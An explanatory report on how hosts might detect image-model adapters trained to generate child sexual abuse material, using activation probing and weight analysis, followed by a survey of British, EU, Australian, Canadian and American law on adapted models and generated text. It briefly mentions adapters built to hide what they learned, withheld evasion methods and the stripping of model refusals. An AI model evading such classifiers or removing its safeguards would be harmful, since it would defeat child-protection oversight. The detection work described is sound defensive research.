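A host needs to know whether someone trained a particular upload to make abuse material, which is a narrower question than a developer has to answer. It may be able to find out without running a conventional test, because an adapter changes the base model's internal calculations, and adapters trained for similar purposes may change them in similar ways.

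Suriyakumar and colleagues look for these changes with a method called Gaussian probing, a form of non-generative assessment. The tester gives an image model the random noise from which it would normally make a picture, but no prompt, and stops short of producing the picture:

1. The tester attaches the adapter to its base model.
2. A computer draws a block of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (the familiar bell curve) and feeds it to the model.
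3. As the model processes the noise over 30 steps, software records the activations at a few chosen layers. Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next.
4. The software averages the activations over all the steps and repeats the process with many other blocks of noise.
5. A simple classifier compares the overall average with those of adapters whose purpose is already known.

In symbols, the average is

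Φ(Δ) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ (1/*T*) Σₜ *H*⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ).

Here Δ is the adapter, νⱼ is one of *m* blocks of noise, *T* is the number of steps, and *H*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the set of activations at step *t*. Suppose there were only two blocks of noise, two steps and one activation, which was 1.0 and then 1.4 for the first block, and 0.8 and then 1.2 for the second. The block averages would be 1.2 and 1.0, and Φ would be their average, 1.1. A real Φ contains a long list of such averages. Averaging removes most of the accidental effects of any one block of noise and keeps the adapter's consistent effects.

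The researchers first tried the method on lawful material. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, and repeated the experiment with three image models of 860 million to 12 billion parameters. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier couldn't rely on habits of the people who make each kind of adapter. Gaussian probing separated the two groups almost perfectly, but so did a simpler method that classified a compressed version of the adapter's raw weights.

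A harder test used adapters trained on picture collections the classifier had never seen. Both methods still did well, and the one using raw weights did better on two of the three models. But that method could also distinguish one collection of ordinary pictures from another. This suggests that it relied partly on quirks of the collections, which might not help with new uploads.

The researchers then compared the methods on more than 1,000 adapters from a public host. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen pornographic adapter higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gaussian probing scored 0.924 and the raw weights 0.920. After the researchers changed the files in a way that didn't affect what the adapters did, the raw-weights score fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing scored 0.943.

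### The test on abusive adapters

The test on real abusive adapters required the classifier to label each adapter as ordinary, adult or abusive. The roughly 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters came from a public host.

| Base model | Abusive adapters tested | Abusive adapters caught | Ordinary adapters flagged as abusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 18 | 18 | Under 1% |
| Middle | 34 | 34 | Under 1% |
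| Largest | 74 | 74 | 4.21% |

The classifier also flagged roughly 2 to 4% of the adult adapters. Some of these flags may be correct, because people could have included abuse material in the training data for adapters they uploaded as adult pornography. Nobody could check this by generating images. Security restrictions and computing costs limited the test of the largest model to four blocks of noise per adapter, compared with 512 for the other models. This smaller number may have contributed to the largest model's higher rate of false alarms.

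The method caught every abusive adapter, which is impressive, but few were tested. If it missed 15% of such adapters, it would still catch 18 out of 18 about one time in 20, because 0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05. For the largest model, the same calculation doesn't rule out a miss rate of about 4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the results show that the groups can be separated under these conditions, not that detection would be nearly perfect in practice. Several of them work for Thorn, which may help other organisations use the method, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.

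The researchers decided against searching for the inputs that best revealed abusive adapters. Such inputs might have led a model towards abuse material, so the search itself might legally count as intent to generate it. Random noise avoids that problem, but the tester still has to run the suspect model.

### Using only the weights

In July 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute described a method that examines a model's weights without running the model (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*). They first looked at what other information a host could use. Of the 63,288 image adapters they collected from a large host, only about a fifth came with a detailed record of their training. Descriptions can also be false, because uploaders write them.

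An adapter adds a table of corrections, BA, to the base model's weights. Any such table equals a sum of simple patterns:

BA = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, *v* is the direction in the layer's input that triggers the change, *u* is the direction in which the output moves, and σ is the strength of the effect. For each layer they examine, Africa and colleagues keep *u*₁, the output direction of the strongest pattern. They join these directions into one list of numbers and give it to a simple classifier.

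An adapter for a particular subject has to push the model's output towards that subject, so *u*₁ should reveal what the subject is. The length of *u*₁ is always 1, so it records the direction of the push but not its strength. For example, if an adapter pushes the output by (3, 4), *u*₁ is (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the adapter's strength changes the push to (6, 8) but leaves *u*₁ the same.

The researchers used no abusive or pornographic adapters. Their main collection was 957 harmless ones in seven categories, including birds, landscapes and synthetic faces grouped by apparent age. Age was a lawful stand-in for the presence of children in abuse material. For comparison, they also ran Gaussian probing on the same adapters, with the following AUROC scores.

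| Task | Weights only | Gaussian probing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinguishing adults, youths and children | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Distinguishing kinds of animal | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Distinguishing all seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the two methods raised the score for the seven categories to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each detects something the other misses. When tested on 627 adapters unrelated to age, the age classifier didn't confidently assign any of them to an age group. It was less accurate on adapters designed to hide what they had learned, scoring 0.83, though it still recognised hidden child subjects well (0.96). The researchers withheld two other evasion methods that worked moderately well.

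The main weakness of these experiments is that they use adapters trained to draw children as a stand-in for abusive ones. Such an adapter may belong to an illustrator of picture books or a parent making birthday cards. A classifier would have to recognise both children and sexual content in the same adapter to identify abuse, and these experiments can't show that it would. The age classifier could be useful sooner on a host that bans all photorealistic depictions of minors, like the one in Thorn's programme, because it wouldn't need to find sexual content to enforce that rule.

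An authorised tester in the UK could apply both methods to a set of seized adapters, without generating anything, and compare the results with what police already knew about each file. If the methods still worked on adapters from cases that were not used to develop them, hosts would have good reason to use them.

### How many innocent uploads a host would flag

As with image classifiers, most flags are false alarms when abusive uploads are rare. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that users of one host train hundreds of thousands of adapters in a month. Suppose a host receives 100,000 adapters in a month and one in 1,000 is abusive, though nobody knows the real rate. A test that caught all 100 abusive adapters and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 99,900 would produce 999 false alarms, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct.

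In general, the share of correct flags is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of uploads that are abusive, *d* is the share of those that the test catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table assumes that the test catches every abusive adapter among 100,000 uploads.

| Assumed share that is abusive | False-alarm rate | Abusive adapters flagged | Innocent adapters flagged | Correct flags |
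| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.21% | 100 | 4,206 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.21% | 10 | 4,210 | 0.2% |

Reviewers can usually check a flagged image by looking at it, but generating images to check a flagged adapter could be a crime. They would have to rely on the adapter's description, its sample pictures and the uploader's history, or send the file to someone with legal authority to test it. Even in the most favourable row of the table, a host that automatically deleted every flagged adapter would remove the work of about ten innocent people for each abusive adapter.

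A second test with its own false-alarm rate of 1% would reduce the 999 false alarms to about 10 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The mistakes of Gaussian probing and the weights-only method are probably somewhat related, so the real improvement would be smaller. A host could also delay publication of flagged adapters while it investigates, which would harm innocent uploaders less than deletion and still keep abusive files from spreading.

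### Whether the methods work on language models

Neither team tested a language model. Gaussian probing relies on image models turning noise into pictures. Language models have no equivalent starting point, so researchers would have to give them random or harmless text and record their activations without letting them write an answer. The weights-only method would be easier to transfer, because language model adapters also consist of a correction BA. Africa and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training a model for a narrow purpose left readable traces inside it.

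An abusive purpose may be harder to recognise in a language model's adapter than in an image model's. An image adapter often has one obvious subject, such as a person's face. A language model adapted for grooming may look much like one adapted for friendly customer service, and an adapter trained on abusive stories might resemble one trained on survivors' memoirs. Methods that examine adapters can't find anything when someone has customised an unchanged model by prompt, because there is no adapter.

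Researchers could settle much of this with lawful material. They could train several hundred language adapters on conversations between fraudsters and their victims, as a stand-in for grooming, and several hundred more on equally friendly but innocent conversations. They could then test whether the classifier can tell the two groups apart in new adapters trained on conversations from different sources. If it succeeded only when both groups came from familiar sources, it would probably be recognising writing styles.

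If the classifier passed, the researchers could give it to an authorised organisation that held abusive language-model adapters seized by the police. Catching all of about 60 adapters would be good evidence that the classifier catches at least 95% of similar ones, since a classifier with a 95% catch rate would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, no false alarms on about 3,000 ordinary adapters would suggest a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000. A host with 100,000 uploads a month might then have to review up to 100 innocent ones, which a small team could do.

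## What the law says about adapted models, generated images and text

A law against AI-generated child abuse material can apply to the output, the adapted model or the company. Laws on output make it a crime to create, keep or share an abusive image or text, whatever tool produced it. Laws on adapted models apply even if nobody has used the model to generate anything. Laws on companies hold developers, hosts or chatbot operators responsible for what other people do with their products. Legislators wrote most of these laws with images in mind, so the legal status of text varies much more between countries.

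### The British offence, element by element

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds three sections to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 46A contains the new offence, 46B contains most of the defences, and 46C deals with company officers. These sections cover England and Wales, and the government intends the offence to apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland too.

A person commits the offence by making or adapting a thing for use in creating CSA images or facilitating their creation, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. Someone who trains an abusive adapter therefore commits the offence even if they later delete it, as does someone who downloads one but never runs it.

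The word "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. It therefore covers an adapter file, a full model with the adapter merged into it, and a website that makes abuse images to order. An adapter is covered even though it does nothing without its base model, because facilitating the creation of abuse images is enough.

A CSA image can be an indecent photograph of a child, a pseudo-photograph (an image that looks like a photograph) or a "prohibited image", a category for certain pornographic pictures that don't look like photographs, including cartoons and animations. An adapter made to draw abusive cartoons is therefore illegal too. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) counts 82 AI-generated prohibited images in 2025.

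Section 46A distinguishes an abusive model from a general one by the words "for use", and it has no exemption for AI developers. The government promises not to criminalise them in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but this relies on the argument that nobody made a general model to produce abuse images, even if it may be able to. A developer who knew that offenders liked its model would probably still not commit the offence, because expecting misuse is different from building a model for it.

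Section 46A doesn't require making abuse images to be the only or main purpose, so someone who adapted a model to make both adult pornography and abuse images could be guilty. The verdict would probably depend on evidence of purpose, such as the training pictures, the file's name and the maker's messages.

| Defence or protection | Conduct it covers | What must be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrequested file | Possession | The person didn't ask for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time |
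| Ignorance | Possession, supply and offering to supply | The person didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect |
| Work against crime | Any | The person acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings |
| Official functions | Any | The person acted for an intelligence agency's functions or Ofcom's online safety functions |
| Storage of a user's file | Storage by an internet service | The provider didn't know what it was when the user provided it, and removed it promptly on finding out |

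Defendants have to prove the first four defences. The defence for work against crime isn't limited to the police, so a charity or host that examined an adapter to help an investigation might rely on it. But a defence that requires an organisation to prove its purpose at trial is a poor basis for routine research, which is why the separate testing defence matters. The defence in section 46B applies only to a charge under section 46A, so it wouldn't by itself excuse anyone who went on to generate images.

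### When a model host becomes responsible

The storage protection covers any service available over the internet, including model hosts. Companies that only carry data or keep temporary copies have separate protection. A host has no duty under section 46B to search for abusive models, but it must promptly remove one, or disable access to it, after learning that it is abusive. The Act doesn't set a deadline in hours for doing this.

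A host would presumably know that a file was abusive if it exactly matched a model that Thorn had verified. A flag from an automatic test is much weaker evidence. If only one flag in 11 is correct, the host has reason to suspect each flagged file but doesn't know that any particular one is abusive.

A person loses the ignorance defence once they have cause to suspect, but the storage protection, as worded, lasts until the host knows. A host that ignores its flags could therefore stay protected for longer than one that investigates them. Other online safety duties may reduce the incentive to ignore flags, but the new offence doesn't remove it.

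The protection also covers only storage, and some hosts do more than that by running users' adapters on their own computers and returning the pictures. Such a host would need to show that it didn't know and had no cause to suspect, or that the adapter wasn't made for abuse.

### Penalties and commencement

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine or both. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also register with the police as a sex offender. A director or manager who consents to or connives at a company's offence is also guilty. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) confirms that the offence applies to individuals and companies.

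Section 46B also allows the prosecution of UK nationals and UK companies for acts in other countries. It doesn't extend in the same way to foreign developers or hosts, which matters because many open models and the largest hosts come from outside the UK.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but the offence in section 72 didn't take effect that day. Under section 255, most provisions, including section 72, start on a date that a minister sets by regulations. The law firm DWF notes in its guide to the Act that only certain provisions started on 29 June. In late July, the official legislation website still marked section 72 as not in force.

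Powell, in *MOJ circular*, reported on 9 November that four more sections were in force, covering child abduction and some kinds of pornography, but section 72 was not among them. Until section 72 comes into force, keeping an adapted model is not an offence under it, although making abuse images with AI, or possessing them, is already illegal.

### Three adapted models under section 46A

Courts have yet to interpret section 46A, so what follows is a reading of its words.

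Parliament had image adapters trained on abuse images in mind when it wrote this law. Whoever trains such an adapter makes a thing for creating CSA images, whoever uploads it supplies it, and whoever downloads it possesses it. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that the adapter had ever produced an image. The training images would usually support further charges, because possessing them is also a crime.

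An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of one child is harder to judge. A parent could make such a file for birthday cards, and an offender could make a nearly identical one for abuse. The main legal question is why the person made the file, which a classifier cannot determine by recognising the child's face.

The law also appears to cover a text model adapted to help make abuse images. The model produces no images itself, but it would facilitate their creation if someone had trained it to write instructions for an image generator or to solve the technical problems of running one. The case would be weaker if someone had removed the model's refusals on every subject, because the defence could say that its maker wanted it to answer anything and had no particular interest in abuse.

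The same reasoning could apply to a model customised by prompt. A saved set of instructions is "information in electronic form", and a chatbot built on it is a service. If someone wrote the instructions to make the chatbot help create abuse images, the offence might apply even though the model's parameters never changed.

A text model that only writes sexual stories about children, or only plays a child in written role-play, appears to fall outside the offence. Text is not a photograph, a pseudo-photograph or a prohibited image, however detailed it is.

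Coaching for grooming falls between these cases. A model adapted to help an adult arrange a meeting with a child wouldn't normally be covered, because it wouldn't facilitate the creation of images. But CSA images include real photographs, so the offence might cover a model adapted to help someone coerce a child into sending such photographs. Ministers described the offence as a response to image generators, so a court might hesitate to apply it to such a model.

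### Other British laws on text and chatbots

Since 2015 it has been a crime to possess an item containing advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. Parliament aimed this offence at so-called paedophile manuals. The original offence didn't cover advice on making pseudo-photographs or prohibited images, so it missed most guides to generating abuse images with AI. According to the government's factsheet, the 2026 Act extends the offence to advice on making either.

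A chatbot's written advice on abusing a child could count as such an item if the user saved it. It is less clear whether the model itself could. The 2015 law defines an item to include anything in which information is recorded, and a model fine-tuned on abuse manuals holds some of their information. But nobody can read the advice in the model's parameters, and the model produces it only when someone asks a question.

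Fiction falls under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which covers written material that would tend to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. The Act makes it an offence to publish such material, or to keep it in order to publish it for gain, but not simply to own it. An operator that sends abusive stories to paying users might therefore be publishing them, while someone who generates the same stories at home and shows them to nobody probably isn't.

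When an offender sends a child messages that a model wrote, the law treats them as the offender's own. The offence of sexual communication with a child covers an adult who, for sexual gratification, sends a child under 16 a sexual message or one intended to encourage a sexual reply. It can therefore cover a message with no sexual words if prosecutors can prove what the sender wanted. It does not cover the person who adapted the model unless that person knowingly helped the sender.

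Britain's 2026 Act also requires operators of AI chatbots to protect users from illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, according to uktech.news' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). Older laws determine what content is illegal, so an operator might have to decide whether a particular story is obscene before knowing whether the duty applies. The duty also doesn't cover a model running on a private computer.

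Parliament created separate offences for tools that make fake intimate images. The Home Office published police guidance on them, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, in October 2026. These offences don't help with text, but they may help against "nudifying" services that accept pictures of anyone, including children, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that someone built the tool specifically for child abuse.

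### The European Union

The EU is changing both its criminal law and its rules for AI companies. In March 2026, during negotiations on the criminal law, the Internet Watch Foundation asked for a ban on creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse material, with no exceptions. It wanted the ban to also cover instructions for making the material and models fine-tuned to produce it.

On 22 June, the EU's governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a revised directive to combat child sexual abuse, according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* (2026). The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) says the directive covers new technological offences and gives prosecutors more time to bring cases. It will also punish people who groom children to produce or share abuse material, and those who pay to watch live-streamed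 abuse, according to Digital Journal's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026).

Nobody can be prosecuted under the agreement itself, because a directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve and each country has to write the offences into its own criminal code. The national wording will matter most for adapted models. Under a law against using AI to make abuse images, police would have to wait until someone had made an image. A law against possessing the model, like the British one, would let them act earlier.

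The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly to companies in every member state. A May agreement to loosen and delay some of its requirements also added a ban on AI applications that can create sexualised deepfakes, Köver reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026). Member states gave the revised rules final approval at the end of June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

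Unlike a criminal offence, a product ban lets regulators fine a company or force it to withdraw an application without proving that anyone wanted to abuse a child. The AI Act's partial exemption for free and open-source software doesn't cover banned practices, so developers can't avoid the bans by publishing their code.

A company that sells a "nudifying" application is an obvious target of the ban, but it is harder to decide how to treat a general open-weight model that makes such images only after someone adapts it. If regulators treated every adaptable image model as a banned application, they would prohibit most open image models, but ignoring adaptation completely would let developers publish models with safeguards that anyone could remove in an hour. The ban concerns deepfakes, so it isn't aimed at written stories or grooming messages.

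### Australia and Canada, where text can be illegal

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, child abuse material includes material that depicts or describes a child in sexual activity, if reasonable people would find it offensive in the circumstances. The child doesn't have to be real. Using the internet to obtain or share such material can lead to 15 years in prison. Someone who gets an abusive story from an online chatbot could therefore be prosecuted in Australia for an act that might not be an offence in England.

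In July 2025 Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, introduced a bill that would make it an offence to use the internet to download, access or supply technology designed to create child abuse material, and a separate offence to collect or distribute data for training such technology. Because the Australian definition of this material includes descriptions, the bill could apparently cover a language model designed to write abusive stories. The British offence covers only images and has no separate provision on collecting training data.

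Australia also regulates hosts through a binding standard from its online safety regulator, eSafety, which has applied to "model distribution platforms" and some generative AI services since December 2024. A platform's terms must forbid the use of its models to make child exploitation material, and the platform must act when users break those terms. This duty is more active than the one in section 46B, under which a host risks prosecution only after it knows about a particular file.

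Canada has treated some written material as child pornography since 1993. The Criminal Code covers writing that advocates or counsels sexual activity with a child, and writing whose dominant characteristic is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. It is an offence to possess either kind.

In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possessing child pornography but made an exception for written or visual works that a person creates alone and keeps only for their own use. The judges wanted to keep the criminal law out of private diaries and sketchbooks.

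It is unclear how this exception would apply to text produced with a language model. A user who types one sentence and receives ten pages may not count as their sole creator, while someone who writes most of a story and uses a model to correct the grammar has a stronger claim. If courts decided that generated text never qualifies, Canadian law would treat two identical private stories differently when a person wrote one and a model generated the other.

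### Virtual images and the American constitution

American law on generated images depends largely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Obscene material is an exception. Broadly, material is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home.

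The court treated real child abuse images differently. In 1982 it allowed states to ban their distribution even when they weren't obscene, because making them harms a child and circulating them repeats the harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it allowed a ban on possessing them at home. It distinguished *Stanley* because Ohio was trying to protect the victims and destroy a market, not control what the owner thought.

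In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that appeared to show a child. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The usual grounds for a ban are that an image is obscene or that making it involved a real child, and the law covered images that met neither.

The government also argued that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images encouraged abuse, that they helped sustain the market for images of real children, and that prosecutors couldn't always tell the two apart. The court rejected all four arguments. On the market argument, it reasoned that few people would risk prison by abusing a real child if an indistinguishable fake would do.

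In 2003 Congress responded with a narrower law. It covers obscene images of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, and prosecutors don't have to show that the minor exists. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, challenged the part that punishes possession.

### The Anderegg ruling

*United States v. Steven Anderegg* (LAW.co, 2026), an appeal court opinion, contains the government's allegations. In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram account that appeared to have sent AI-generated abuse images to a child. The police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home. According to the government, he had installed an image generator on his laptop, added components that extended what it could depict, and made hundreds of sexual images of children.

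Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16 and possessing them. They conceded that the images didn't show a real child and couldn't be linked to one. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. The appeal judges had to assume the allegations were true, so their ruling isn't a finding that he did any of this.

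On 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because the computer and the software had crossed state lines. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed them too, and that the charge still punished possession at home. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material depicting adults. The judges found that the 1969 decision had depended on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

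The government then repeated the arguments about grooming, normalisation, the market for real images and the difficulty of identifying fakes. The judges said they had "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to current technology, but the Supreme Court had already rejected each argument, and a lower court can't overrule it. The judges noted that the 2002 decision left room for stronger evidence linking virtual images to abuse. The government hadn't supplied any, and the judges looked at the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

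| Material | Keeping it at home | Distributing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images of a real child's abuse | A crime | A crime |
| Obscene generated images with no real child | Protected on the facts in Anderegg | Can be a crime |
| Generated images with no real child that aren't obscene | Protected | Protected |
| Innocent pictures of a real child altered to look sexual | Not decided by the Supreme Court in 2002 | Not decided by the Supreme Court in 2002 |

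The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it concerns only the facts alleged against one defendant. The charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor remained, so the appeal court didn't decide whether someone whose private possession of images is protected can still be punished for making the same images in private.

It also has little bearing on images of real children. When an adapter reproduces a known victim's face, each picture involves an identifiable child, so the government could not make the concession it made in this case. The Supreme Court observed in 2002 that altered pictures of real children are closer to real abuse images because they affect those children's interests. Many of the adapters that hotlines have found would produce images of this kind.

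Judge Lee, joined by Judge Kolar, wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. He also argued, though the government had not, that demand for generated images might increase demand for real abuse images if developers or offenders need real ones to train models. This kind of harm justified the decision in *Osborne*. Researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. The argument is strongest for adapters trained deliberately on abuse images and weakest for a model that combines separate, lawful subjects.

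None of Anderegg's four charges concerned the modified generator. Under a law like Britain's, prosecutors could also have charged him with adapting the software if they could prove his purpose. A similar American law would have to overcome the argument that code and model parameters are also speech, though courts are more likely to uphold a ban on tools made for a crime than a ban on ideas.

The 2003 law covers only visual depictions, so American prosecutors have to use general obscenity laws against text, and they have sometimes succeeded. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), another federal appeal court upheld convictions that included some for obscene emails with no pictures. But *Stanley* expressly protects what a person reads alone at home. A story that someone generates on a private computer and never sends has at least as strong a claim to protection as Anderegg's images.

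### When a company can be liable

Criminal liability for a company usually depends on what its managers knew or intended. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (January 2026), Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues worked through scenarios under German law and concluded that the people responsible for a model could sometimes be criminally liable along with the user who made the images. These people could include independent developers, researchers and company representatives.

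Researchers concluded that a company's liability depends partly on the type of image, the company's moderation policy and the model's purpose. These are interpretations, not court decisions, but they suggest that a company can't assume it is safe from liability just because a user typed the request, especially if it promoted the model for uncensored sexual content and removed the usual safeguards.

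American companies have long relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from most civil claims over content that somebody else provided. The law fits generative AI poorly because a generator makes the picture itself instead of carrying one that a user made, as a social network does. If courts decide that the company helped create the content, the protection won't apply. Section 230 has never prevented federal criminal prosecutions.

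Suing a company that only publishes weights would be harder than suing one that runs a chatbot. A victim would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, even though an offender had adapted the model and might have used another instead.

The Arkansas law of 2025 avoids part of that problem by letting the state's attorney general sue over missing safeguards. A public authority can more easily obtain the developer's records and compare its precautions with those of other companies than a victim can. Such a suit also spares a child from taking part in a case to prove that the company should have been more careful.

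### Whether developers of general models should be liable

The main argument for extending liability to developers is that the developer may be the only company able to act before an offender has a private copy of the model. If the developer pays nothing when children are harmed, it has too little reason to spend money on prevention.

A common rule could also protect careful developers from their competitors. If every image developer had to filter out adult content, users who disliked filtered models would have fewer alternatives, so each company would lose fewer customers by filtering. Voluntary promises can't provide this protection, because the companies that gain most from breaking them don't have to sign.

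Manufacturers are already expected by law to consider some predictable misuse of their products, which supports Kamachee and colleagues' argument about foreseeable harm.

The strongest objection to holding developers liable is that none of them can yet prevent a determined person from adapting a model. If the law punished developers for every harmful adaptation, their only legally safe choice would be to keep all capable models closed. Parliament would then have restricted open weights without debating the restriction.

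Another difficulty is that someone else deliberately commits the crime, and criminal law does not normally hold one person responsible for another's free choice unless the first person intended to help or at least knew about the plan. Extending a serious sexual offence to an engineer who had neither that intent nor that knowledge would also weaken the stigma the offence is meant to carry.

If liability depended on knowledge, it could discourage safety work. A company that tested its model and found a weakness would create evidence against itself, while one that never tested could plead ignorance. Section 46B may already give hosts this incentive. Developers also have an excuse not to test, because testing for abuse images can be illegal.

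Enforcement would also be uneven. A court can fine a company with offices and customers in its country, but it has little power over an anonymous group that publishes weights from abroad, and offenders could download those weights instead. Most internet regulation has this problem, and it isn't a reason to do nothing, but it limits how much safety a national law can provide.

It is harder to say what a careful developer should have done about text than about images, because filtering the training data is less practical for text. Liability for every abusive story could do considerable damage, since developers might respond by making language models refuse doctors, lawyers and survivors, and it would not stop someone who removes the refusals.

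These objections are stronger against criminal liability for what other people do with a model than against a civil duty to take specified precautions. Such a duty could require a developer to screen its training data for known abuse material, test versions of the model with the refusals removed, record the results and explain its decision to release. The developer would be liable for skipping these steps, but not for every later misuse if it had done them properly.

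This would partly answer Lord Davies's question about what standard companies should meet, though a regulator would still have to check the quality of the work. The law would also have to give developers a legal way to run the tests.
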